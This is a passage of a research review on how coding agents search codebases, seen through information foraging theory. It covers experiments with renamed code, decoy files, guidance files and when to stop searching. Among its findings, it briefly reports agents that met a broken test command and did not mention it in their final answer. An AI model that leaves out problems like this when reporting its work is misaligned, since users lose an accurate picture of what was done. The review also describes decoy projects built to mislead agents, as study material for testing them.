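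Zhuo and Liu's experiment also shows that an agent's surroundings are not enough to predict its behaviour. Without a budget, the four models explored substantially different amounts, even with the same tools, tasks and codebases. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) examined 143,209 runs and found that agents with nearly equal results could work in reproducibly different ways. A model's history evidently matters too, so the theory is better suited to predicting how one agent will change its search when the cues or the effort of searching change than to predicting how many files agents in general will read.

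### Different prices

Even an agent that weighed its costs perfectly would not search like a person, because the same actions have different costs for each.

| Action | Developer | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read the next method in a file | A glance down the screen | Nothing extra if the agent has read the whole file |
| Go from a method's use to its definition | One click in an editor such as Eclipse | Often a text search followed by a read |
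| Return to code seen earlier | Find the tab and reread the code | No tool call while the text is in context |
| Read five files | Five times the reading | A single step, if the agent can request them together |
| Keep an irrelevant file to hand | One more open tab | The model processes the text again at every later step |
| Search for another hour | Growing tiredness | No tiredness, but a fuller context |

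These differences undermine the best simple predictors of human navigation, which favour nearby and recently visited methods. People go back to earlier code partly because they can't keep it all in mind. An agent that reads a whole file at once doesn't need to move from one method to the next, and it rarely needs to go back. The marginal value theorem also doesn't predict when such an agent should leave the file, though it could still apply to a folder of files.

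Links between files also matter less to an agent than to a programmer. Rombaut found that eight of 13 coding agents leave navigation to the model and give it general text-search tools. With these tools, an agent that knows a file's path can open it in one step, however many links a programmer would have to click to reach it. The other agents in the survey rely more on the harness to work out how the code fits together. Aider, for example, analyses the dependencies between files and uses them to estimate which files are relevant. This is enrichment, and Aider does most of it before the search begins.

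Agents may also find code from memory instead of by following a scent. Zhuo and Liu's codebases included Flask and scikit-learn, popular Python projects that the models had very probably seen in training. An agent that opens the right file in Flask on its first attempt may be remembering where it is, like a programmer returning to an old project. In some runs, Zhuo and Liu told the agents to treat any familiarity with the code as a weak hint and to rely on evidence. This barely changed how many turns the agents took or how much code they read, so either they had not been relying much on memory or the instruction did not stop them. A convincing test of foraging theory would need code that the model had never seen.

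Researchers also have to decide what to count as a cost. Huo and colleagues count each document a model judges as one unit of cost, as they would for a human judge, and acknowledge that this ignores how much text the model processes. That would be a serious omission for a coding agent, because a file uses far more tokens over a run if the agent reads it early. *Codebase-Memory* (2026) cites a benchmark, LoCoBench-Agent, in which agents that explored code thoroughly used tokens less efficiently. But the user pays for those tokens, so the expense affects the agent's behaviour only if training or instructions make the agent take it into account.

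### Has anyone tested this?

No published study appears to have tested the theory on coding agents, or to have given developers and agents the same tasks in a large codebase and compared which files they opened.

The closest comparison, *Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022), used single files. It tracked the eyes of 25 developers as they answered questions about short programs, such as what would happen if a particular call were left out, and gave three language models the same questions. It then compared where the developers looked with the models' attention weights, the numbers that control how strongly each piece of text influences a model's processing of later text. The correlation was 0.23 for the largest model, where 1 is perfect agreement. A more elaborate measure based on the same weights correctly predicted which line a developer would look at next 47% of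 the time, compared with 42.3% for a method based on other developers' eye movements. This is modest evidence that the models and the people found similar lines relevant. It is little evidence about search, because the models received each program whole and had no tools for finding more code.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks in fields including engineering, data analysis and design. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even visual design, while people mostly worked through graphical interfaces. The study did not look at code navigation specifically, but it shows that agents can do the same task very differently from people.

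A comparison would also need a good model of how people search, and word similarity may not be one. *Dynamic signatures of collective knowledge through navigation in a network* (2026) studied Wikispeedia, a game in which people try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. A model that always moved towards titles similar to the target's did not reproduce the players' routes, while a model based on where players clicked came closer. An agent that closely followed word similarity might therefore be searching less like a person.

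Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour's paper is a thought experiment about people who use chatbots to find information, so it is less relevant to agents than it sounds. The human is the forager, and the language model is part of the environment. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour suggest, for example, that users may treat a chat as one long patch and that they can't tell what better answers they are missing, but the paper doesn't test these hypotheses. It also cites earlier research on people using screen readers, which found that the design of the environment kept them from following scent and perhaps from weighing value against effort. If the theory can fail for people when their tools change, it needs to be tested separately for agents.

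Several engineers have used the theory as a design for agents that search documents:

- *Scent of Knowledge* (2025) treats a model's intermediate reasoning and search queries as its judgements of scent, and trains the model to improve them.
- *SCOUT* (2026) describes an agent that forages in long texts by keyword search, skimming and close reading, much as a coding agent does in code.
- West and Dragut built a system that collects web pages on a theme and abandons a group of pages when it becomes less productive than earlier groups, or looks likely to. On four topics, the system found more relevant pages than web crawlers and ordinary search agents did.

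These systems show that foraging rules can improve a search. They don't show that an agent without such rules would follow them anyway.

### Five predictions

The predictions about cues are better supported than those about effort, because a model learns from human text what names usually mean but not how much work it takes to follow them. All of the predictions concern an agent working in code it did not see in training.

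1. **Names:** An agent finds the right file sooner when names and paths describe what the code does. It would count against this if replacing them with meaningless names made no difference.
2. **Price:** When two files look equally promising and the agent can see their sizes, it tends to open the smaller one first, especially when its budget is tight. The prediction fails if neither size nor budget affects the choice.
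3. **Leaving:** An agent moves on from a folder sooner when its recent reads there have turned up nothing useful. A length of stay unrelated to what the agent found would refute this.
4. **Excess:** An agent whose training rewarded only success reads more code that it never uses than a similar agent whose training also charged for length. Equal amounts of unused code would refute this, provided that neither agent was short of room.
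5. **Returning:** An agent seldom rereads unchanged code that is still in its context. The prediction fails if agents return to such code about as often as Ko's developers did, in roughly 30% of their moves between related pieces of code.

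## Do names and other cues guide agents' searches?

If agents follow scent, removing descriptive names should make them search longer, and adding useful cues should help them find the relevant code sooner. Researchers tested both predictions in 2026, mostly on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from popular open-source Python projects such as the web framework Django. The agent gets the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its code change passes the project's tests.

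### Taking names away

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised these projects so that the code looked different but did the same thing. They used four kinds of rewriting, separately and together:

1. A language model rewords the issue, and a second model checks that nothing essential is missing.
2. The project's own files, folders, classes and functions get new names.
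3. Functions and classes appear in a different order within a file.
4. A language model rewrites the code around the bug so that it does the same thing in another way.

A translator between the agent and the real project does the renaming. It splits names into words and replaces each word the same way everywhere. In Chen and colleagues' example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and any other name containing "Query" gets "Ledger" too. When the agent requests a renamed file, the translator fetches the real one. Names from Python or outside libraries stay the same.

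| Model | Success, original names | Success, new names | Actions, original names | Actions, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 20.5 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46.2 | 98.1 |

New names alone raised the average number of actions by 33% to 112% and cut the success rate by 6 to 7.4 percentage points. None of the other kinds of rewriting cut it by more than 3.4 points. That comparison may slightly understate the effects of the third and fourth kinds, because Chen and colleagues applied them only to the files or passages that the correct fix changes, to save computing time. Rewording the issue left the success rate unchanged for two of the models, although DeepSeek took a third more actions.

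With all four kinds together, success fell by 6 to 14.4 points. The largest fall was for a fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 issues that models seemed to have memorised best.

Under the full rewriting, 82% of GPT-5.4-mini's extra actions and 84% of DeepSeek's were exploration: listing folders, searching, reading, and running small pieces of code to see what they do. Those shares would be unremarkable if agents spent four-fifths of their actions exploring anyway, but they show that the rewriting didn't mainly cause trouble with editing or testing. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched, while DeepSeek's largest single category was running small pieces of code, which can reveal what a function does regardless of its name.

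### One Django bug, searched for twice

Chen and colleagues describe one Django bug in detail. Django automatically creates methods with names like `get_FOO_display()`, where FOO is a field's name. In this case, the automatic method overwrote one that the programmer had written by hand.

With the original names, the agent listed the project's contents and searched for `get_.*_display` in `django/db/models/`. The search returned two files. The agent opened the first around the matching lines and found that Django installs its method without checking whether one already exists. After looking briefly at the second file, it identified the fix, which was to add that check. The whole run took 37 actions.

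In the disguised project, the same file was `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py`, and the method names followed the pattern `render_%s_label`. The agent listed the current folder, then all the Python files, then the top of the project, and searched both the source code and the tests before it opened the right file. It then read the surrounding code, more tests and some configuration files, and set up a small reproduction of the bug to confirm that this was the right place. This run took 217 actions and ended with the same code change.

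This case is extreme, since the average number of actions only roughly doubled even for the model that the disguise slowed most. But it shows that the agent had used familiar names both to find the file and to recognise that it was the right one. The agent spent much of the second run confirming what the original names had made obvious.

### Meaning or memory?

PFIS, the model of programmers' navigation that measures scent by word overlap, would predict little change from this renaming because, as Chen and colleagues describe it, their translator also changes the names in the issue. Suppose it replaced "invoice" with "bridge" and "currency" with "harvest" throughout the online shop from earlier. The bug report would now read "Bridge email shows wrong harvest", and the link to `formatTotal` would have "bridge" and "harvest" near it. The words would be just as rare and match just as often,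 so the similarity would still be 0.46 and PFIS would predict the same routes.

The overlap probably wasn't perfect in practice. Chen and colleagues write that the agent in the Django case had to confirm that the new names corresponded to "the original display-method behavior", which suggests that some of the old wording was still in the issue. A placeholder such as `get_FOO_display` appears nowhere in the code, so a translator could easily miss it. The full rewriting also rewords the issue, which can remove inessential names. Still, these gaps alone seem unlikely to have made agents search twice as long.

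One explanation is that agents respond to what names mean. A folder called `django/db/models` evidently relates to databases, while `LedgerSuite` sounds like accounting software. If this is right, the new names carry less scent, or a misleading scent, even though they match the issue.

The other explanation is memory, since the models had very probably seen Django and the other projects in training. Chen and colleagues checked for this by giving models an issue's identifier and a few fragments of its text, with no access to the code. They revealed more of the text each round, while human experts looked for details in the answers that the model could not have got from the prompt. Every model they evaluated showed clear evidence of such knowledge on more than 65% of the issues, and could recall parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. An agent that knows a project this well is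 hardly foraging, and renaming removes the remembered names that would lead it to the right code.

To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues took 110 issues that people had filed after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The full rewriting now made much less difference to that model:

| GPT-5.4-mini | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Change in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | +76% |
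| Issues newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% | +8% |

The gap between 76% and 8% suggests that memory explains most of the extra searching on SWE-bench Verified, at least for this model. The unchanged success rate is weaker evidence because the model solved only 19 of the 110 issues. A loss proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have meant solving four or five fewer, a difference that chance could offset.

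Even the remaining 8% may be partly due to memory, because a new issue can come from an old project. Chen and colleagues found that the rewriting added more actions in long-standing, widely used projects, which fits the memory explanation. However, GPT-5.4-mini's searches grew less than any other tested model's when only the names changed, so other models might have shown a larger effect on the new issues.

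There is some evidence that the meaning of names matters as well. Chen and colleagues also gave two models 144 questions about three other projects, Conan, Reflex and Streamlink. New names raised GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 18% and lowered its average score from 70.4 to 66.4. They raised DeepSeek's actions by 41% but barely affected its score. The memory check covered only SWE-bench Verified, so these models may have known the three projects too.

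Agents on SWE-bench Verified therefore probably find the relevant code faster than they would in a company's private code, which they have no memory of. The most likely explanation for the results on newer issues is that agents in unfamiliar code rely heavily on words that the issue and the code share, because a disguise that largely preserved those words hurt performance only a little. This doesn't show that names are unimportant in unfamiliar code. A proper test would use private code, replace its names with meaningless strings, and leave the issue in plain English.

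In *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark issues are so full of file and function names that agents can find the code by matching words, without working out how it fits together. They wrote 25 queries without such hints, including one for finding every function with more than 15 parameters, except those named `__init__`. Existing methods for finding code did far worse on these queries than on ordinary issues.

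This supports the idea that agents depend on shared words, but the queries are an odd test of foraging. They provide no scent by design, and a sensible programmer would write a short script to count the parameters instead of browsing. Xu and colleagues take a similar approach, using a model to turn the question into a logical query and running it against a database of facts about the code. For the example, their system finds two functions in an astronomy library, with 19 and 17 parameters.

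### Following the wrong sign

Cues can also point to the wrong place. In *SWE-Replay*, Ding and Zhang (2026) describe an issue whose text names `message.py` as the likely location of the bug, although the fix belonged in `utils.py`. A common way to improve an agent's results is to let it try the same issue several times from scratch and then pick the best code change. That didn't help here because the agent fixated on `message.py`. Scent-following would produce this result, since each new attempt starts with the same issue and cues.

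Ding and Zhang's remedy is to start about half of the later attempts in the middle of an earlier one. Their program first discards attempts that broke existing tests. It then groups the remaining steps by which files the agent had explored before them, and gives each group a weight of

e^(1/v)

where v is the number of steps in the group. A group with one step is about two and a half times as likely to be chosen as a group with ten. Within the group, the program favours steps where the agent wrote many paragraphs of reasoning, on the assumption that these were important decisions. The agent then takes a new step from that point. In the example, it branched out to `utils.py` and fixed the bug.

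On SWE-bench Verified, this method led agents to visit rarely explored files more often than fresh attempts did. It cut costs by 11% to 17%, but the success rate rose by only 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points. On another benchmark, with 300 issues in nine programming languages, the success rate rose from 31% to 38%. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from visiting rarely explored files. In a smaller experiment with 50 issues, favouring rarely explored groups over random ones raised the success rate from 56% to 58%, a difference of one issue. Fixation on a plausible file is a problem in some cases, but these results don't show that it is a common reason for failure.

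In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted misleading cues. They renamed the file that needed fixing and put a folder with its old name in its place. A short file in that folder passed on the contents of the renamed file, so the rest of the program still worked. They placed decoys nearby that closely copied the real file but that the program never ran. They also hid connections to outside libraries behind chains of four intermediate files and moved constants, such as numerical limits, into separate data files.

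Average success across eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files agents read rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Each of the three changes lowered success on its own, but by less than all three together. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell the least, from 75.2% to 63.2%, and GPT-4.1's fell the most, from 38.4% to 18.2%.

Part of the extra reading was unavoidable, because an agent that needs a constant's value must now open the data file. The decoys make the study a better test of whether agents can tell a promising file from the right one, but memory is a problem here too, because an agent that remembers the path of a Django file will go straight to the folder that replaced it.

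Li and colleagues also looked at the order of the agents' actions, using the formula

p(a → b) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times anything follows a)

In the altered projects, agents were more likely to follow one exploring action with another and less likely to follow it with an edit. Li and colleagues call this "exploration drift" and suspect that the agents could reach the right files but couldn't work out how they fitted together.

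In one test, researchers told agents what kinds of tricks the projects contained. For example, some files were decoys and a folder might stand in for a renamed file, but the agents weren't told which ones. The agents then attempted new tasks in the same projects, including one where they had to identify which of several similar files the program used. Success on that task rose from 36% to 61% for GPT-5 and from 60% to 85% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

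The description left the code and its cues unchanged, but the agents could now interpret those cues. This supports Lawrance and colleagues' distinction between a cue on the screen and the scent a searcher gets from it. The description was also unusually helpful because it explained a puzzle the researchers themselves had set.

Misleading names can affect what agents write as well as where they look. *NameTrap* (2026) found that six coding agents produced insecure code more often when variable names were chosen to mislead than when the names were random or neutral.

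### Arranging the search results

Adding cues is a form of enrichment, and the simplest place to add them is in the output of a search tool. *RepoNav* does this for a search that finds pieces of code with a similar meaning to the agent's query. Instead of returning the usual flat list, RepoNav groups the pieces by file and ranks each file by a mix of its best match and the average of its top three. For the leading files it shows:

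- up to two functions whose names match the query, with their line numbers and the functions in the same file that they call or that call them
- a few other functions from the same file
- a shortlist of up to four functions to inspect, with a reminder to compare them before choosing

The agent can also ask for an outline of any file, listing its functions and classes without their code.

The researchers tested this with seven models on 560 issues. They asked each agent to name the places that needed changing and counted an answer as correct if its first five suggestions included all of those places.

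| What the agent could use | Right files | Right functions |
|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 73.3% | 44.1% |
| Plus a flat list of search results | 75.3% | 48.4% |
| Plus file outlines on request | 75.5% | 50.9% |
| RepoNav | 77.4% | 55.7% |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because both versions use the same search index and let the agent ask for the same outlines. The gain of almost five points in finding functions therefore comes from how the results are presented. Better cues may not explain the whole gain, because the reminder to compare functions is an instruction. The experiment tested only whether agents found the code, so it doesn't show whether they would fix more bugs.

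The results suggest that names mislead agents within files as well as between them. Between 44% and 58% of the wrong functions the agents chose were in the right file. The researchers attribute this to "premature anchoring", in which an agent settles on a prominent function, often one that merely receives a request and passes it on, before looking at its neighbours. The student whose navigation Piorkowski and colleagues tried to predict saw neighbouring methods while scrolling. An agent that reads only the lines around a search match doesn't come across other methods this way.

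### Signposts for agents

Many projects now include a guidance file for agents, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. It may describe the folders, list the commands for running tests, and explain the project's conventions. The harness puts the file into the agent's context at the start of a run. In foraging terms, this is enrichment done before the search starts, and it ought to make the search shorter.

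Two early studies disagree about whether guidance files make agents more efficient. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that with a guidance file, agents' median completion time fell from 99 seconds to 70 and the median amount of text they generated fell by 17%. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found that guidance files raised costs by about 20% and made agents take more steps. They tested four agents on 300 issues from well-known projects and on 138 tasks from 12 less familiar ones, whose developers had written their own guidance files.

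In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, files written by a language model lowered success by 0.5 points on the well-known projects and 2 points on the others, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Gloaguen and colleagues also counted the steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed, which is close to a direct measure of whether signposts improve scent. Guidance files did not meaningfully reduce this count for any agent, although most of the files contained an overview of the project. One agent, using GPT-5.1 mini, took significantly longer with a guidance file. It issued several commands to find the file and read it more than once, even though the text was already in its context.

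A likely reason is that the overviews repeated information already clear from the names. An agent gets no new scent from being told that the `billing` folder contains the billing code. Agents did follow the practical instructions in the files. For example, they used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also searched more, read more and ran more tests, which accounts for the higher cost.

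Both findings may be right, because the first study measured time and generated text on small, focused changes, while Gloaguen and colleagues measured steps and cost on a broader range of issues.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Codex averaged 32 tool calls with or without guidance. But one project's context file included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes to run. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, but one would expect such a saving, because an agent can't tell from a name how long the tests will take.

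Even a signpost that shortens the search may leave the success rate where it was. Success depends on two things:

chance of success = chance of finding the right code × chance of fixing it once found

In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, agents touched at least one of the right files in 97% of cases. Suppose an agent that finds the right file 97% of the time succeeds on half of its tasks. If perfect cues raised the 97% to 100%, its success rate would rise from 50% to about 51.5%. An experiment with a few hundred tasks could not distinguish such a small gain from chance, even if the agent found the file much sooner on every task. Better cues could raise the success rate more where a fix involves several files, or where the agent finds the right file but picks the wrong function.

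The mistakes agents make after finding the code support this explanation. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined false statements that agents made while working on issues. Only 11.3% referred to the wrong function, field or file, or to one that didn't exist. Most were about real parts of the code whose behaviour the agent had misunderstood. Khatri found the same kind of failure among attempts that narrowly missed. In one task, the agent needed to renew a login token before it expired but wrote code that tried again after the token had failed, a mistake that an overview of the folders would not have helped it avoid.

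### Where guidance raised success

Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, did get better results with guidance. They started with a short file that described a project's structure and gave general advice. A language model then invented ten small bugs in the project, tried to fix each in a single attempt, criticised its attempts, and edited the guidance to prevent the same mistakes. It repeated this up to five times. For Django, the model replaced the general advice with rules such as tracing inheritance through a particular file.

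The test of the guidance used SWE-bench Verified and a small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and repeated the whole benchmark four times. On average, the agent solved 25.5% of issues without guidance, 28.3% with the initial file and 33.0% with the refined one. With the refined guidance, the agent produced a code change that the benchmark could test for 56.2% of issues, up from 41.7%. The share of those changes that were correct was about 59% both with and without guidance.

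Shepard and Albrecht conclude that the guidance helps agents reach the right file but doesn't improve their fixes. The second claim is well supported. The first is less certain, because a tidy edit to the wrong file would usually still run and fail the tests, so it would count as testable. Also, almost half of the lines the process added were about procedure, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, and these may just have helped the agent finish. Shepard and Albrecht did not test a version without the information about files, and they name this as the most important next experiment.

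Shepard and Albrecht have some evidence that finding files matters. With the refined guidance, the agent reliably solved 31 issues that it didn't reliably solve otherwise. Most of these were small fixes, and among them Shepard and Albrecht saw a common pattern in which the issue named a feature that users see, but the fix belonged in an internal module with a different name. Searching for the feature's name would tend to lead to the wrong file. Django, which has a standard layout, accounted for 9 of the 31 issues, compared with about 14 expected from its share of the benchmark. Two scientific libraries with less predictable layouts, scikit-learn and xarray, accounted for about twice as many as expected. The numbers are small, but they fit the theory, because guidance should help most where names are poor clues to where the code is.

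This agent also had more to gain from guidance than those in the other studies, because Shepard and Albrecht limited its context to 16,000 tokens and cut off long outputs, which left it little room to browse. The guidance helped only when the agent had enough steps to use it. With a limit of 25 steps, it made no clear difference. At 50 steps, the refined file did worse than the initial one (23.4% against 29.8%), apparently because the agent used up its steps reproducing and tracing the bug before it could fix it.

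Guidance that suits one model may harm another. When Shepard and Albrecht gave Qwen's refined guidance files to Nemotron, a model of similar size, its success rate fell to 13.2%, from 28.4% with no guidance. Nemotron often responded to the detailed rules by writing about what it would do instead of running commands.

Written cues also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project that stopped using `print` for progress messages but whose guidance file still recommends it. Across 40 projects, two agents could see the current practice in the surrounding code but gave more weight to the outdated file, following it in most of their choices. They followed the code nine times out of ten when the user's instructions included one added sentence saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation.

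An outdated cue may only create some extra work for an agent. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) reports on agents whose guidance gave a test command that no longer ran any tests. They still fixed the bug in nearly every run and recovered from the bad command in 130 of 133 encounters, though recovering took additional tool calls. Whether they told the user about the problem depended on when they encountered it. In one set of 20 runs, Claude Sonnet usually came across the command while checking its fix, and it named the outdated test folder in its final answer in 17 of them. In another 20 runs, it came across the command earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never named the folder.

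## When should a search stop, and when do agents stop?

Names and search results affect where an agent looks. Foraging theory also has one rule for how long a searcher should stay in one place and another for what is worth reading there. Ecologists developed both for animals in the 1960s and 1970s. Deciding when to end the search needs a separate rule, and it is the decision researchers have measured most closely in agents.

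### Leaving a patch

In 1976, the ecologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, which describes when an animal should leave one patch of food for another. A bear eating berries from a bush, for example, gets them quickly at first, then more slowly as the bush empties. If it leaves each bush too early, it spends most of its day walking, but if it stays too long, it eats slowly while there are full bushes nearby. According to the theorem, the bear should leave when the rate at which it is getting berries falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including walking time.

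If all the patches are alike, that moment comes when

g'(t) = g(t) / (b + t)

Here g(t) is the total gain after t minutes in a patch, g'(t) is the rate of gain at that moment, and b is the travel time to the next patch. The right-hand side is the average gain per minute over one round of travelling and feeding. Staying longer raises that average while g'(t) is above it and lowers it once g'(t) falls below it.

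Suppose a programmer who reads a folder for t minutes gains 10(1 − e^(−t/5)) points' worth of useful information. The folder holds ten points in all, and each minute yields less than the one before. The current rate is 2e^(−t/5), and the equation then gives these results:

| Minutes to reach the next folder | Best stay in minutes | Share of the folder's information gained | Average points per minute |
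|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 78% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 54% | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 18% | 1.65 |

Great tits behaved this way in a 1977 experiment by R. A. Cowie, staying longer in each patch when the patches were further apart. Guinea pigs and armadillos later showed the same general pattern but used up more of each patch than is optimal under the theorem. The simulated apple-gatherers trained with reinforcement learning also stayed too long.

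A coding agent can usually open another file in a single step, so the marginal value theorem predicts many short visits. But the theorem assumes that a searcher finds information at a steadily falling rate, and in code the one line that matters may come after 300 that don't. It also assumes that the searcher knows the average rate across the whole project. Folders differ widely, and an agent in an unfamiliar project doesn't know that average. Researchers don't seem to have compared how long agents stay in a folder with what they find there.

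Short visits can also lead to errors that the theorem does not account for. In the RepoNav experiments, for example, agents found the right file but settled on the wrong function in it.

### Choosing what to read

The other rule, the diet model, applies to a forager that comes across items of varying quality. It should take an item only if the gain per minute of handling it is higher than the rate it would get by ignoring such items and pursuing only better ones:

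v / h > V / (S + H)

One item is worth v and takes h minutes to handle. A better item is worth V and takes S minutes to find and H minutes to handle. This model applies to Pirolli's example of a woman who should delete her junk email when orders come in often enough.

In code, handling means opening and reading a file. Suppose a programmer finds a clearly relevant file after every four minutes of searching. Each one is worth 12 points and takes two minutes to read, which yields 12 / (4 + 2) = 2 points per minute. A vaguely named `helpers.py` has an expected value of 3 points and also takes two minutes to read. Reading it would yield only 1.5 points per minute, so the programmer should skip it. If relevant files turn up only once in ten minutes of searching, they yield 12 / (10 + 2) = 1 point per minute, and `helpers.py` becomes worth reading.

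For an agent that treats reading as taking almost no time, h is close to zero. If it treats reading `helpers.py` as taking a hundredth of a minute, the file yields 300 points per minute. Even a file worth a tenth of a point yields 10 points per minute, still more than the 2 from clearly relevant files. Such an agent should read nearly everything it comes across, because almost any file has some chance of being useful.

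The cost of a run depends more on how many turns an agent takes than on how much it reads. *TurnCost* (2026) examined runs of two models in two harnesses and found that the number of turns, meaning rounds of the agent's loop, accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost. The size of the tools' output accounted for only 4%. A typical output was short, with medians of 118 to 286 tokens, while every extra turn makes the model process the whole history again. To save money, an agent should therefore be fairly generous about what it reads within a turn and strict about whether to take another. A file of 24,000 tokens would still be expensive to read, but few outputs are nearly that long.

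### Ending the whole search

Both rules assume that the forager will keep foraging and wants the highest possible rate of gain. A programmer with one bug wants to find the fault and stop. The question is then whether one more look is worth its cost:

look again if p × V > c

Here p is the chance that the look will improve the answer, V is the value of the improvement, and c is the cost of looking. This rule gives the earlier result that the agent should read eight files when each costs 2% of the value of a fix.

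The chance of improvement depends on how good the current answer is. Suppose a fix is worth 100 points and reading another file takes effort worth 2 points. If the programmer's diagnosis is wrong, the file has a 15% chance of revealing the right one. A programmer who is 80% sure of the diagnosis gains 0.2 × 0.15 × 100 = 3 points on average by reading the file, and should read it. At 90% sure, the average gain is only 1.5 points, so the programmer should stop.

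This rule and the marginal value theorem can lead to different decisions. The `billing` folder may still hold plenty of interesting information about currencies after the programmer has found the fault, so following the theorem would mean staying when the search should end. Or the folder may have nothing more to offer before the programmer finds the fault, in which case the programmer should leave the folder but continue the search. Looking only one step ahead can also miss the value of two files that are useless separately but decisive together, so a series of fruitless reads doesn't prove that the next one will be fruitless.

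Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, write the trade-off for a coding agent as

U = λQ − cost

where Q is 1 if the code change is right and 0 if it is wrong, and λ is the value of a solved task. An agent can't compute this during a run because it doesn't know Q, so developers give it simpler signs to go by. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, written for a 2025 model, suggests telling the agent to stop gathering context when it can name the exact content to change, or when about 70% of the top search results point to one area. OpenAI had reason to offer such rules, because its *gpt 5 for coding cheatsheet* describes GPT-5 as thorough in gathering context by default. Both signs could be present when the agent has the wrong file, as it did when it fixated on `message.py` in Ding and Zhang's example.

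### Making an agent answer after every step

A trajectory shows how long an agent searched, but it doesn't directly show when the agent had read enough. In *JET*, Choi, Han and Lee (2026) estimated that point by making agents answer early. Their agents wrote answers to questions about how real Python projects work, rather than changing code. They had up to 30 steps to search for text, view files and run read-only commands.

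For each run, the researchers did the following:

1. After every step, they gave the agent everything it had read so far and told it to answer immediately, without using any more tools. They collected three answers per step.
2. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each answer against a reference answer for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. The researchers averaged the three scores.
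3. They marked the step with the highest average, which they call the "golden step". If several steps tied, they took the earliest.

Their term for tool calls after the marked step is *over-exploration*. Suppose the average scores after each of six steps are 14, 25, 36, 36, 35 and 36. The third step is marked, and the last three calls are over-exploration. The term covers calls made after the agent had enough information for the best answer it would give, which may be much worse than the best possible answer.

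On SWE-QA-Pro, a benchmark of 260 questions, the average score of these forced answers levelled off while many runs were still going. In one run, the answer after the third call scored higher than the final answer 26 calls later. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different agent for answering questions about code. That agent's scores rose by less and less as the step limit increased, and were almost identical at 20 and 30 steps.

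One of Choi and colleagues' examples involves tox, a tool that runs a Python project's tests under different versions of Python. The question was how tox turns a label like `py310` into the location of a Python interpreter on different operating systems. The researchers compared two versions of the same small model, one trained to imitate a stronger model's runs and the other trained on shortened copies of those runs. Both found and read the two relevant files, `interpreters.py` and `constants.py`, within 11 calls.

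At that point, the first agent wrote that it had "a good understanding of the system" and would also check the helper scripts. It then read tests, configuration code and other files until it reached the step limit, after 29 calls. Its answer scored 32 out of 50. The second agent wrote that it had a comprehensive understanding and answered straight away, scoring 41. The two agents had different training, so the nine-point gap may not be due to the 18 extra calls. But the example shows that an agent can say it understands the system and still keep searching.

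### Teaching agents when to stop

Choi and colleagues' training method, also called JET, cuts each recorded run at its marked step. A stronger model then writes a short message for the agent, naming the files it has examined and stating that it has enough information to answer. The best of the forced answers from that step follows the message. The researchers trained the agent on these shortened runs, giving the words of the message five times the usual weight.

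They did this with two models of about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B. Some training used each model's own runs on 400 questions, and some used 1,000 "expert" runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the trained models on SWE-QA-Pro, which is scored out of 50, and on SWE-QA, which has 720 questions and is scored out of 100.

| Model and training | SWE-QA-Pro: calls | Score | SWE-QA: calls | Score |
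|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, original | 18.1 | 30.9 | 19.6 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3, own runs shortened | 12.2 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3, full expert runs | 22.7 | 37.1 | 22.2 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3, expert runs shortened | 16.7 | 35.9 | 15.9 | 47.5 |
| Ministral, original | 14.7 | 35.8 | 14.7 | 46.3 |
| Ministral, own runs shortened | 12.9 | 34.8 | 13.1 | 46.0 |
| Ministral, full expert runs | 23.7 | 35.1 | 22.4 | 51.8 |
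| Ministral, expert runs shortened | 19.1 | 36.9 | 18.4 | 53.8 |

Training the models on shortened versions of their own runs cut their calls by 11% to 33%, while their scores fell by about one point at most. This is the study's best evidence that many of the original calls were unnecessary.

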